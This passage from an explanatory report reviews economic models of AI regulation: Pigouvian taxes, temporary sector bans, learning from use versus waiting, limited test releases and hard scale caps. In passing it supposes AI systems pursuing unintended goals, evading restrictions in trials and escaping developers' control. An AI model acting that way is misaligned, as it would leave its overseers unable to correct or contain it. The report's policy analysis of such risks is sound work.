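|---|---|---|
| Damage to society (δ) | 4 | 1.5 |
| Damage that companies bear (γ) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Companies' yearly gain from adopting, minus their expected loss | +$12.0 billion | +$8.6 billion |
| Society's yearly gain, minus its expected loss | −$20.8 billion | +$7.5 billion |

Both sectors adopt, although only accounting should. Social media would also have started first, because it has less to lose.

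### Taxes and temporary bans

The government can correct this with a yearly tax on using the new technology, set separately for each sector at

μλη(δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

This is the model's Pigouvian tax. In the example, it is $32.8 billion for social media and $1.1 billion for accounting, so only the accountants adopt the technology.

The government has to collect the tax before any disaster. Taxing the damage afterwards would no longer change what companies do, because those able to abandon the technology would already have done so. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore doubt that companies would believe a government that promised such a tax.

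The correct tax changes by g_N − λ(1 − μ) a year, because potential damage grows while each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. In the paper's example at the lower growth rate, the tax falls by 1.4 percent in the first year and eventually disappears. If λ were smaller than g_N, the tax would eventually rise without limit, even as everyone became more confident that the technology was safe.

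A uniform tax can't correct the wrong order of adoption. It would have to exceed $12.0 billion to stop social media from adopting the technology, but accounting stops adopting at $8.6 billion. The best uniform tax in this example keeps both sectors from adopting, so society loses the $7.5 billion it would have gained from accounting. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can restore the optimum only if the sectors that do the most damage to society also bear the most damage themselves, and even then the government has to keep adjusting the rate.

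When the government can't set a tax for each sector, it can temporarily ban the new technology in the most dangerous sectors and let the others choose freely. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox. They prove that if companies in every sector ignore part of the damage, some such ban always improves on an unregulated market. Companies in a dangerous sector start too early, so a ban that ends slightly after they would have started prevents only use that does more expected harm than good. The best ban has an end date because a longer one begins to hold back sectors where adoption has become worthwhile. In the example, banning AI in social media alone gives exactly the right result. The government can also combine a ban with a uniform tax, which generally works better than either alone.

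This is probably the most practical result in the paper, because a regulator only has to identify the worst sectors, without putting a figure on each one. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that the European Union's AI Act already singles out high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure and employment decisions. Sorting by sector works less well for catastrophic misuse, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose model that a company bought for accounting.

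### Learning without use

In the paper's example at the lower growth rate, no sector uses the new technology for 18 years, but society learns as much about its dangers in that time as it would if everyone used it. A disaster in those years would reveal that the technology is dangerous without hurting anyone. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of use for simplicity, and add that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for dangers that show up in tests, such as a model's skill at breaking into computers, but effects on students or voters may appear only once millions of people use a system.

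Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that society learns only by waiting, which Gans calls "lab learning". Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) classify the model the same way in *Technology Speed Limits*. If information comes only from use, the case for delay can reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to future work.

Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post about the working paper, also lists selective early use among the arguments for going faster. Another is that a rival country with less reliable safety procedures might go ahead. The model omits this risk because it has only one economy. At the higher growth rate, after forty years without a disaster, a country on the optimal path would produce about 36 percent less than one that had adopted the technology in every sector,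 and few governments would accept falling that far behind a rival. The post also lists the risk that a regulator might push development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor.

### A disaster that society survives

People survive a disaster in the model, and sectors that had not adopted the technology suffer no damage. But if every sector had adopted it and half could not switch back, yearly damage in the paper's example would exceed the economy's entire output. Acemoglu and Lensman count a dollar lost in such a collapse the same as a dollar lost in good times. If a dollar matters more to people when they have less, the model's planner is probably not cautious enough.

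The chance that a dangerous technology causes a disaster also stays at λ however capable the technology becomes. Doubling a system's capability doubles the damage from a disaster but doesn't make one more likely. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), by contrast, the chance of disaster rises with capability, which fits loss of control better.

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) studies the risk that AI causes extinction. Its planner decides once how many years to use AI, weighing faster growth in consumption against a lower probability of survival (summarised in Markus Academy lecture notes, 2023). Acemoglu and Lensman note that Jones's answer depends heavily on how much people dislike risk and on whether there is a limit to how well off consumption can make them. His planner learns nothing along the way, so the model cannot capture the value of waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's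 model, each sector can protect itself by not adopting the technology, so it makes sense to admit the safest sectors first and ban the technology in the least safe ones. That reasoning would fail if a single AI system could kill everyone, because a sector that stayed out would be no safer than one that had adopted.

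## Learning about harm by using AI: Gans's case for faster adoption

In their case for delay, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence about AI's dangers arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans drops that assumption in his 2025 Economic Policy paper on adoption. In his main model, regulators discover a harm only if people adopt the technology, so they are as uncertain after a year without adoption as they were before it.

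Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Gans argues that generative AI may demotivate students by making assessment harder, while personalised teaching may help them in the longer run. A laboratory test would pick up the direct effect but not how schools and students adapt. Testers may also look for the wrong harms. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), officials in the first years of steam trains feared that passengers would suffocate at speeds over 20 miles an hour and paid too little attention to boiler explosions, which were a much greater danger.

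### The model

A regulator chooses what share of the economy uses AI in each of two periods, which the examples below treat as years. The first year's share is x. Full adoption brings benefits of B a year. If the technology is harmful, full adoption also does damage of D a year, and D is larger than B, so nobody who knew it was harmful would want to start using it. The regulator initially believes the technology is harmful with probability μ.

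If it is, the first year's use reveals this with probability x. Adoption of 20 percent therefore gives a 20 percent chance of discovering a harm that exists. Damage can also go unrecognised, so a quiet year is reassuring but proves nothing. It lowers the probability of harm from μ to

μ(1 − x)/(1 − μx).

If the regulator discovers harm, it withdraws the technology in the second year when adoption is reversible, but can only refuse to expand use beyond x when adoption is irreversible. Gans's regulator sets adoption directly, so the model gives the best adoption speed for society and doesn't cover what companies would choose.

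### An example with the same evidence from two sources

Suppose B is $100 billion, D is $300 billion and μ is 35 percent (invented numbers, with no discounting). Full adoption then loses $5 billion a year on average. A regulator that waits a year faces the same odds the next year and still refuses adoption, so waiting has no value.

If 20 percent of the economy adopts the technology in the first year, the expected loss that year is $1 billion. Out of 100 technologies like this one, 35 are harmful, and the first year reveals 7 of them. The remaining 93 include 28 harmful ones and 65 safe ones, so if no harm appears in the first year, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to 30 percent. Full adoption in the second year then has an expected gain of about $9.7 billion. The 7 percent chance that the regulator withdraws the technology after the first year reduces the expected value of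 the second year to $9 billion. Subtracting the first-year loss leaves an expected net gain of $8 billion.

The table compares this with lab learning, in which the chance of discovery is 20 percent at any level of adoption. The table assumes that adoption is reversible.

| First-year adoption | Expected total if evidence comes only from use | Expected total if evidence comes from waiting |
|---|---|---|
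| None | $0 | $9 billion |
| 20 percent | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Full | $60 billion | $4 billion |

At 20 percent adoption, the regulator learns the same amount in both columns. If that information comes with time, the regulator could avoid the first year's $1 billion loss by waiting. If it comes only from use, the regulator can't learn anything without taking that loss, and should still try the technology even if it expects more harm than good.

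Full adoption does best in the first column because it is certain to reveal a harm. More generally, with β for the value today of a dollar next year, full adoption is worthwhile in the reversible case if

μ < (1 + β)B/(D + βB).

This follows from the payoffs in a 2024 draft of the paper, whose printed solutions contain algebra slips. Without learning, the limit would be B/D. In the example, the chance to learn raises the tolerable risk from 33 to 50 percent.

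### When early users cannot go back

If adoption is irreversible, the technology goes on harming its early users after the regulator has found the danger. A discovery helps only the 1 − x of the economy that has stayed out. The expected value of learning from use is therefore

βμx(1 − x)(D − B).

This is zero without adoption, because nobody finds anything, and zero again with full adoption, because everyone is already committed. The best first-year share lies in between:

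x = 1/2 + (B − μD)/(2βμ(D − B)).

If the formula gives more than 1, the answer is full adoption, and the regulator should also check that the result is better than never adopting. With the example's numbers, the best first-year shares are as follows.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
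| 25% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Learning from use therefore does not always favour faster adoption. When adoption is irreversible, it leads an optimistic regulator to hold part of the economy back and a moderately pessimistic one to start. A regulator who learns by waiting should be more cautious. At a 30 percent risk of harm and a 20 percent chance of discovery, full adoption in the first year would gain $10 billion on average, but it would also carry a 6 percent chance of discovering the harm and being stuck with a $200 billion loss in the second year. That expected loss of $12 billion exceeds the gain, so this regulator should wait. At the same odds, a regulator who learns from use should let 58 percent of the economy start.

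Gans treats only the two extremes, but the cases in between matter for policy. If half of the early users could give the technology up after a discovery, the best first-year share at a 35 percent risk would rise from 46 to 93 percent. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a newspaper commentary by Gans (2024), recommends finding ways to make AI adoption more reversible. He says this is difficult with social media. Many people now worry about its effect on children's mental health, but the platforms are so widespread that there is no simple regulatory fix.

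### When the first serious harm is the catastrophe

Everything above assumes that the regulator is still there to use what it learns. In the example, discovering the harm costs nothing beyond the ordinary damage of the first year. Suppose instead that people discover it through a disaster, which withdrawing the technology afterwards can't undo. The modest start has a 7 percent chance of setting one off, so a disaster costing more than about $114 billion would outweigh its $8 billion advantage. With the $100 trillion catastrophe from the report's first example, the expected loss would be $7 trillion.

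The catastrophe that Gans models, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is of this kind. In the model, more capable systems are both more likely to pursue unintended goals and harder to contain. The regulator would learn for certain that a system was dangerous only when it was too late to act. A year without a catastrophe would still be some evidence of safety, but the regulator could get that evidence only by taking the risk and being lucky.

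Gans applies his model to harms he considers "not unprecedented in recent history", such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. He attributes most fears of catastrophe to a future artificial general intelligence, not to the prediction machines that companies were using when he wrote. His argument therefore doesn't address the case for delaying a system because it might escape control. Putting a chatbot into more schools would teach us a good deal about its effects on education, but very little about whether a much more capable successor would obey its developers.

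### Warnings that come in time

The argument regains some force if smaller, related accidents happen before large disasters. A boiler explosion kills people nearby, but engineers can then examine the wreck and fix other boilers. Catching an AI system evading a restriction in a limited trial could be similarly informative. Such an incident is useful only if it shares a cause with the larger disaster and happens early enough for people to act on what they learn.

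In Gans's model, any signal from the first year arrives before the regulator decides about the second. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, by contrast, Liski and Salanié (2026) model a planner who can trigger a catastrophe by pushing something, such as atmospheric carbon, past an unknown threshold, but who sees the result only after a random delay. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice. The first crack triggers the danger, and the skater may still turn back until the ice breaks, but the planner cannot observe the crack.

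They use "legacy of the past" to mean the probability that past experiments have already triggered a catastrophe. This probability falls as time passes without a catastrophe, and it is higher after a fast recent increase than after the same increase spread over many years. So if AI's harms take years to surface, a lack of visible harm soon after a rapid expansion is weak evidence that AI is safe.

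The best response depends on how much the planner can still limit the damage. If pulling back would reduce it a lot, the planner should be more cautious at first when the legacy is larger, and can resume experimenting once enough time has passed without a catastrophe. If pulling back would hardly help, the planner should experiment more, because the catastrophe is probably coming anyway and the benefits are available only until then. Liski and Salanié illustrate this with pandemics and climate change, but it is not obvious which case fits AI.

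The modest start in the two-year example is also worth less if harms take longer to surface through use. If only half of the discoveries arrive before the second-year decision, the chance of catching a harmful technology in time falls from 20 to 10 percent, and the value of the start falls from $8 billion to $1 billion. If fewer than about 43 percent of the discoveries arrive by then, the start makes a loss.

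### Policies that limit harm after adoption

Gans also asks what happens if society invests in limiting the damage, which lowers D. His examples include social security and education for displaced workers, tools against misinformation, and cybersecurity. To protect the historical record from convincing fakes, he suggests a digital library with time stamps that nobody can alter. He also discusses Hadfield and Clark's proposal for licensed private regulators. These regulators would compete to meet government-set targets and might react faster than a government agency.

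These policies make a harmful technology less damaging to adopt, but they also reduce the value of finding out that it is harmful. Gans concludes that mitigation and faster adoption are substitutes when regulators learn from use, since a well-prepared society has less need to find the problem quickly. When learning happens in the lab and adoption is irreversible, mitigation weakens the reason to wait, so mitigation and faster adoption are complements.

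Mitigation need not slow adoption overall. Suppose it reduces D from $300 billion to $200 billion in the example. In the reversible case, the value of the information from full adoption falls from $70 billion to $35 billion. But full adoption now gains $30 billion a year on average instead of losing $5 billion, so the regulator would go ahead even if it expected to learn nothing. In the irreversible case, the best first-year adoption share rises from 46 to 93 percent. Gans's inference from the reversible case that mitigation lowers adoption holds only for the part of adoption motivated by learning.

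A discovery is also more useful if there is something safer to switch to. Gans therefore wants public funding for AI designs that the market neglects, and cites nuclear power, where military priorities shaped the choice of reactors at the expense of safety and efficiency. (He returns to the direction of research in a separate paper on liability.)

### What supporters of delay can reply

Acemoglu and Lensman point out that early adoption may also increase the risk. The best objection is that learning about harm may require less use than Gans assumes. His case for speed depends heavily on the assumption that information grows in proportion to adoption. If a trial covering 20 percent of the economy found a harm 95 percent of the time, it would be worth $60.5 billion in the reversible case, slightly more than full adoption. In the irreversible case, it would be worth about $47 billion, compared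 with $10 billion for the best policy under Gans's assumption and a loss of $10 billion for full adoption.

A supporter of delay can therefore agree that laboratories miss important harms and still oppose a general release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a choice between immediate release and a limited experiment, after which the regulator approves or withdraws the system. Gans's commentary is much closer to this position than his paper's all-or-nothing result suggests. It recommends more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. A small trial reveals less about harms that depend on scale, such as an election flooded with fake news. For those, Koh and Sanguanmoo point to the danger of irreversibly scaling up a harmful technology to learn about it.

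Delaying adoption also needs a justification. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, show that the prospect of better information justifies earlier prevention only under certain conditions on people's preferences. According to Economic Policy's summary, the case for a pause depends on learning during it. A government that orders a pause without funding tests or research may know no more at the end than it did at the start.

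Each country also has a reason to let others adopt AI first, because it can learn from their mistakes. Gans notes that this usually leads to too little learning overall.

### What incident records could show

Records of AI incidents, if detailed enough, could help settle whether people learn more about harm by using AI or by waiting. The most direct test would compare models of similar ability and age that have very different numbers of users. Finding more kinds of harm in the widely used models would suggest learning from use, while discoveries that depend mainly on how long researchers have had access would suggest learning by waiting. The comparison would have to account for researchers looking harder at popular models.

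It would also matter whether pre-release testers, outside researchers or ordinary users noticed each problem first. A list of public incidents can't show this by itself, because it leaves out the harms that testing prevented. It would help to know when each harm began, when someone recognised it and when the developer stopped it. If people discovered most harms only after they could no longer reverse them, the case for early adoption would be weak even if use was the only way to find them.

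Nobody can study catastrophes before they happen. The closest substitute is to study the most serious incidents so far, and in particular whether milder incidents with the same cause came first, early enough for developers to act.

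## Taxes when developers and regulators disagree about risk: the Guerreiro–Rebelo–Teles model

A limited trial can reveal whether an AI system is harmful, but a developer who thinks the danger is small will want a larger trial than a worried regulator would allow, or want to skip the trial altogether. Guerreiro and colleagues model this disagreement in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Their regulator doesn't know how much harm developers expect from risky work, whereas in Weitzman's model the regulator doesn't know what developers gain from it.

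### What the regulator cannot see

In the May 2026 version, one developer has already built an AI system and can sell licences to households in two periods, the short run and the long run. A licence sells for v, the most a household will pay after allowing for any harm it expects to suffer. Each licence also harms the population as a whole by an amount H, for example by making fraud easier, and nobody knows H in advance. The developer bears a share k of this harm.

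Let E_r(H) be the harm that the regulator expects and E_d(H) the harm that the developer expects. The regulator believes society gains from a release if v is at least E_r(H). An unregulated developer releases if v is at least kE_d(H), so it may release too much both because it ignores harm to others and because it is optimistic.

The regulator can see the price and the result of any test, but not E_d(H). Asking the developer doesn't help, because under a tax that corrects for optimism, a developer can pay less by claiming to be worried. The model also assumes that beliefs are dogmatic, meaning that neither side changes its mind on learning that the other disagrees, and that no developer is more worried than the regulator.

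### One tax for two developers

Suppose (with invented numbers) that each licence causes harm of either 20 or zero, and that the developer bears 30 percent of any harm. The regulator thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so it expects harm of 10. A well-calibrated developer, meaning here one that shares the regulator's view, expects to bear 3. An optimistic developer thinks the chance of harm is only 10 percent, so it expects total harm of 2 and expects to bear 0.6.

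The tax per licence that makes a developer's costs equal the harm the regulator expects is

E_r(H) − kE_d(H).

The tax needed to raise a developer's expected cost per licence to the expected harm of 10 is 7 for the well-calibrated developer and 9.4 for the optimist. If a licence sells for 8, society loses 2 on each one. A tax of 7 deters the well-calibrated developer from releasing the system, but the optimist still releases it because it expects a cost of only 7.6. Raising the tax to 9.4 would stop the optimist, but it would also stop a well-calibrated developer from releasing a better product that sells for 11 and does the same expected harm.

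The regulator in the paper can avoid this problem because it sees the price. It can charge 8 on the harmful product, which takes all the revenue, and nothing on the better one. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that such a tax prevents every harmful release in the second period, whatever developers believe. A single rate therefore leads to wrong release decisions only if the regulator has to set it without knowing what the product is worth.

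The difference between taxes of 7 and 9.4 also depends on how much of the harm developers bear themselves. If they bore 1 percent, like the lab's owners in the earlier example, the right taxes would be 9.9 and 9.98. In the paper's two cases, the developer bears either nothing or as much as a single household, so the difference is zero or negligible.

Optimism matters far more when the government charges for actual harm afterwards, as it does under liability. The well-calibrated developer would expect to bear or pay for the full 10 and would make the right choice. The optimist expects total harm of only 2, so it would release anything that sells for more than 2. This problem remains no matter how little of the harm the developer bears directly.

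### The size of the test

The proof that taxes fail when beliefs are hidden concerns the first period, when the developer can test the system on a share x of households. Suppose a test reveals the harm with probability x^α, where α lies between 0 and 1, so that only a release to everyone is certain to reveal it. When α is low, a test on a few households is almost as likely to reveal the harm as a test on many. Gans's assumption that information grows in proportion to use corresponds to α = 1.

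The best test size for society is

x = (αΛ)^(1/(1−α)),

where Λ is the expected future gain per household from getting a result, divided by the expected loss on each test licence. (If the formula gives more than 1, everyone should take part.)

Let α be one half, and let the second period count half as much as the first. Each test licence loses 2 on average. A result has a 50 percent chance of clearing a system worth 8 per household, so the result is worth 4 per household on average, or 2 after discounting. Λ is therefore 1, and the best test covers 25 percent of households. With 100 households, the test loses 50 on average and has a 50 percent chance of producing a result worth 200, so the expected net gain is 50.

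A first-period tax of 7 leads the well-calibrated developer to choose this test, but the optimist would still release the system to everyone at once. The tax has to be 11 to make the optimist choose a 25 percent test. A tax of 9.4 would offset its underestimate of the immediate harm, but the optimist also overestimates the chance that a test would clear the system, which it puts at 90 percent. At a tax of 11, however, the well-calibrated developer would test on only 3 percent of households.

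If the two types are equally common, the best single rate is about 10.6. The well-calibrated developer then tests on 3 percent of households and the optimist on 32 percent, and society gets about 79 percent of the gain from the ideal test. If developers bore none of the harm, the best single rate would achieve 92 percent of that gain. By the theorem, a uniform rate generally does not reach the optimum, but the loss can be modest.

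These rates are higher than the price of a licence, so a developer would lose money on its test. If the law capped the tax at sales revenue, the rate couldn't go above 8, and at 8 the optimist would release to everyone.

### Test first, then release or withdraw

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. The regulator allows immediate release if the price is at least as high as the harm it expects. Otherwise, it permits a test with a limited number of users. After the test, the regulator updates its estimate of the harm and repeats the comparison to decide between general release and withdrawal.

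In the example, the regulator would limit the test to 25 percent of households. Both developers want to sell to everyone, so both would sell up to the limit, and the regulator does not need to know their beliefs. It would then approve the system if the test clears it, and withdraw it if the test finds harm or produces no result. This second decision is necessary because even a developer that knew the harm was 20 would bear only 6 of it and keep selling at 8.

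A tax can achieve the same outcome if its rate isn't constant. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that takes all of the developer's revenue, and more than all of it in the first period, unless the developer sells exactly the right number of licences. This is in effect a limit on sales. The result therefore supports controlling quantities over charging a constant rate, but it doesn't rule out every tax.

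The policy reaches the social optimum under fairly demanding conditions. The regulator must know what the system is worth to its users, see the test result and be able to enforce its limits. The developer must be at least as willing to release the system as the regulator is, because a limit can't make a reluctant developer run a test. Testing must also have no fixed cost, the system must already exist, and there must be only one developer in one country.

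The case for a limited test also assumes that the regulator can withdraw the system. If a first-period release can't be reversed, Guerreiro and colleagues give the second period no weight, so the regulator either allows or forbids the system. That fits a developer that publishes a model for anyone to copy, but it is too strict when only the test users are stuck with the system, which is the case Gans considers. In that case, the example's test on about 7 percent of households would still be worthwhile, because after a bad result the regulator could keep the system from the other 93 percent.

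People may also overlook harm to themselves, for instance if relying on a chatbot weakens their memory. Suppose a licence gives its user benefits of 11 but also causes them harm of 3. An informed user pays 8, while one who overlooks the harm pays 11. With a tax of 7, even the well-calibrated developer would now release the system, although society still loses 2 per licence. The two-stage policy still works, but as Guerreiro and colleagues noted in 2024, it becomes harder to apply because the regulator must also estimate the harm to users.

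### How the conclusions changed between 2023 and 2026

In their first draft, from November 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues rejected the policy that they recommend in the latest version. They showed that mandatory testing followed by conditional approval does not reach the optimum. They preferred to combine testing with liability, and saw it as an advantage that developers wouldn't need approval. They kept this conclusion in their December 2023 and January 2024 revisions.

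| Version | Testing with approval | Liability or tax on actual harm | Tax on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Falls short of the optimum | Reaches the optimum if developers can pay in full, and comes close with mandatory testing if they can't | Not considered |
| September 2024 | Recommended as second best | Fails if developers are optimistic or can't pay in full | Works if beliefs agree, but impractical if they differ |
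| March 2025 | Reaches the optimum | Fails for both testing and release when beliefs differ | Can get release right but may cause too much testing |
| May 2026 | Reaches the optimum | Works if beliefs agree and developers can pay in full | Works if the regulator knows developers' beliefs, but a constant rate generally gets the test size wrong if it doesn't |

The conclusion about approval changed because, in the 2023 draft, the developer also chose how novel to make its system, and more novel systems were more uncertain. Approval can keep a harmful system off the market, but a developer that ignores most of the harm from approved systems still builds too risky a system. Making the developer liable for all harm corrects its choice of novelty as well.

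In September 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues included the choice of novelty, so they called testing with approval second best. A regulator could in principle threaten to refuse every system that wasn't at the ideal level of novelty, but developers wouldn't believe it, because the regulator would want to approve a system once it existed and looked beneficial. By March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues had dropped the choice of novelty, and the same kind of policy reached the optimum. That optimum is the best use of a system somebody has already built, so it leaves out much that matters for catastrophic risk, including what developers choose to build and any danger that arises before release.

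Liability performs worse in later versions of the model than in the first draft, for two reasons. First, the early results all assumed that developers and regulators expected the same harm, and the 2024 revision introduced disagreement. Second, the first draft assumed that a test reveals the harm exactly. A developer that can lose no more than its revenue would then withdraw a very harmful system, knowing that damages would take everything it earned. In later versions, some uncertainty remains after the test. If a licence for a system sells for 8 and the system still has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 100, the expected harm is 10. But a developer that never pays more than 8 expects to pay only 0.8, so it sells.

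The comparison with medicine also changed. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), an account of the research for general readers, listed safety tests similar to clinical trials among the measures unlikely to be enough on their own. Seven months later, Guerreiro and colleagues compared their preferred combination of testing and approval to drug regulation.

In the 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues are also more careful about when each instrument works. They favour liability where developers know much more than regulators about the risks and the two disagree little, and testing with approval where disagreement is large or damages are hard to collect. They associate the first case with the United States and the second with Europe, where the AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for trying out new products). The European comparison is loose,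 since Genicot (2026), in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act*, describes these sandboxes as tools to support innovation, which is a different purpose from deciding whether a company may release a system.

### Tests that are dangerous or uninformative

The model allows for catastrophic harm, but the harm is always proportional to the number of users. A test on 1 percent of households therefore does 1 percent of the harm of a full release. This assumption is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but not for a system that could escape its developer's control, because one copy might be enough to cause a disaster. Even a small chance of that could outweigh the value of a test, as it did for the modest start in the two-year example.

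The first few users are so informative in the model that the best test always includes some users, as long as the second period counts. If the harmful version did harm of 2,000 per licence instead of 20, the best test would still cover about one household in a million. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that fixed testing costs would leave some systems neither tested nor released, but they omit these costs for simplicity. A regulator therefore can't use this model to determine whether a system is too dangerous to test.

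The value of the policy also falls quickly if tests are less informative. If a test of any given size were half as likely to produce a result, the best test would cover about 6 percent of households and the expected gain would fall from 50 to 12.5. A test may also produce the wrong result. The model allows short-run harm to differ from long-run harm, but its regulator knows how much uncertainty remains after a test, which real regulators would also have to estimate.

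Some developers already limit access to their systems to learn about them. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, as the kind of test that developers in their economic model may choose to run on their own. The example shows that a company will sometimes hold a system back, but not whether it chose the right number of users for society.

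### Whose beliefs should prevail

"Optimal" in these results means optimal according to the regulator's beliefs. If the optimist in the example is right, the policy withholds a useful system. The table shows the expected gain to society for 100 households over both periods. Without regulation, either developer sells to everyone in both periods.

| True chance of harm | Two-stage policy | No regulation |
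|---|---|---|
| 50 percent, as the regulator believes | +50 | −300 |
| 10 percent, as the optimist believes | +330 | +900 |

The policy gains 350 if the regulator is right and loses 570 if the optimist is right. By the paper's standard, it is optimal in both rows because the regulator would choose it either way.

There are reasons to give the regulator's view more weight. People who think a technology is dangerous are less likely to build it, and those who do build it profit from believing it is safe. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than society and don't measure whether they are. They mention Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, and Yann LeCun, who worked for Meta and called such fears overblown. These examples show that experts disagree, but they are little evidence of whether regulators judge the risks better than companies do. Regulators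 can also be biased, and Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may capture regulators.

The hardest case is a developer that knows more than the regulator and is also much more optimistic. A sensible regulator would treat some of that optimism as evidence, but the model rules this out by assuming that beliefs are dogmatic. For harms that tests can safely reveal, records of past tests could help if both sides wrote down their forecasts beforehand. Suppose the developer had forecast a 10 percent chance that each system would be harmful, the regulator had forecast 50 percent, and one of ten comparable systems turned out to be harmful when tested. That result is about forty times as likely under the developer's forecast, so the regulator would have good reason to move towards the developer's view.

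## Speed limits that work whatever the developer knows

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator sees every test result, but real developers learn much about their systems from work that no outsider observes. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a rule that protects society whatever the developer learns privately. They recommend charging nothing for development up to a firm cap, and changing the cap only in response to evidence the regulator itself has. In their 2026 paper on speed limits, the cap also depends on the date.

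### The regulator's problem

Let l be the scale of the technology, such as the size of the largest model or the number of users. The developer can raise l but never lower it, for example because it can't take back a model that others have copied. As l rises, society's payoff v rises if the technology is safe and falls if it is harmful.

The developer's payoff is g(v), where g is an increasing, convex function with g(0) = 0. Convexity means the developer gives losses less weight relative to gains than society does, either because others bear part of the harm or because the developer takes an outsized share of the gains. The developer and the regulator start with the same estimate of the danger. As l rises, the developer learns everything the regulator learns and possibly more.

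To find a rule's worst-case performance, the regulator considers everything the developer might learn, from nothing to the whole truth, and takes the lowest expected payoff to society. The best rule is the one whose lowest payoff is highest. In the papers' notation, the regulator solves

sup_φ inf_F E[V(μ, ℓ*(φ, F, U))].

Here φ is the rule, F is what the developer learns, U is its expected payoff and ℓ* is the scale it chooses. V is society's expected payoff when the probability of safety is μ. The regulator picks the φ that maximizes the expression, after an imaginary opponent has picked the F that minimizes it. In a stricter version, the opponent also picks the developer's preferences U.

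### Why a smooth tax can fail

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe technology brings $1 billion per unit of scale, while a harmful one at scale l does l²/20 billion dollars of damage. The damage is $5 billion at a scale of 10 and $500 billion at 100, the largest scale possible. The technology is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and the developer counts all of the gain but only half of the damage.

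Without further information, society's best scale is 10, which has an expected value of $2.5 billion. The developer would choose 20, where the expected value to society is zero. The developer's preferred scale is twice society's best scale at any odds of safety.

Now suppose the developer keeps testing as it scales up, and the tests sometimes expose a harmful technology. Each period without signs of harm makes the developer more confident, but only just confident enough to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. At a scale of 100, the developer puts the odds of safety at 5 to 1, so one more unit has a five-in-six chance of bringing $1 billion and a one-in-six chance of costing the developer $5 billion. The developer breaks even on average, but society would bear $10 billion of damage if the technology is harmful, so it expects to lose.

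By then, four out of five harmful technologies have been identified as harmful, most of them after passing the scale best for society. The fifth has reached a scale of 100. A harmful technology does $180 billion of damage on average and a safe one brings $100 billion, so society expects to lose $40 billion, which is worse than if the developer had learned nothing.

A tax of $0.25 billion per unit would make an uninformed developer stop at exactly 10. The table compares society's expected payoff, in billions of dollars, under this tax and under a cap of 10. The pattern of weak optimism in the last column differs by rule because the tax raises the confidence the developer needs to continue.

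| | Developer learns nothing | Developer learns the truth before starting | Developer grows weakly optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0 | +50 | −40 |
| Tax of $0.25 billion per unit | +2.5 | +50 | −12.7 |
| Cap of 10, no tax | +2.5 | +5 | +2.5 |

Raising the tax doesn't solve the problem. If scale had no upper limit, any tax below $0.5 billion per unit would allow unlimited expected losses in this example, and at $0.5 billion an uninformed developer would never start. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove more generally that if the regulator doesn't know the developer's preferences and harm eventually outgrows benefit, the worst case is arbitrarily bad under any rule without a hard limit. When the regulator does know those preferences, a tax that rises steeply enough can also prevent unlimited losses, as an early draft of *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out. The hard cap is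 the extreme case of such a tax.

Weak optimism is plausible for AI. A catastrophe would be sudden and extreme, so developers become more confident with each period that passes without one. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore reject the argument that companies can be trusted because they learn as they go.

### No charge below the cap

A tax below the cap can stop useful work. If the developer in the example bore all the damage, it would want the same scale as society, but the $0.25 billion tax would make an uninformed developer stop at 5 instead of 10. Society's expected gain would fall from $2.5 billion to about $1.9 billion.

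Subsidies have the opposite fault of encouraging too much development. Suppose the developer learns before starting that the technology has only a 20 percent chance of being safe. Without a subsidy it would stop at 5, where society breaks even, but with a subsidy of $0.1 billion per unit it would go on to 7.5, and society would expect to lose $0.75 billion. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that free development up to the cap beats every other rule that has the same worst-case guarantee and doesn't switch back and forth between rewarding and penalising development. Their proof covers every way the developer might learn, including those far from the worst case.

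They compare their policy to drug trials, in which companies test on more people at each phase, and to financial sandboxes, in which firms test products on a limited number of customers. They also cite a ten-year review of financial sandboxes by Allen, who found that regulators became "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the companies they had admitted. In the model, such support amounts to a subsidy, which makes companies less willing to stop after bad news.

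The early draft also included a fixed entry fee, because it counted the regulator's revenue as a benefit. In the example, the fee would be about $4.4 billion and the cap would rise to about 13. The fee would be the same at any scale, so it wouldn't affect when the developer stops.

### Learning from scale and from time

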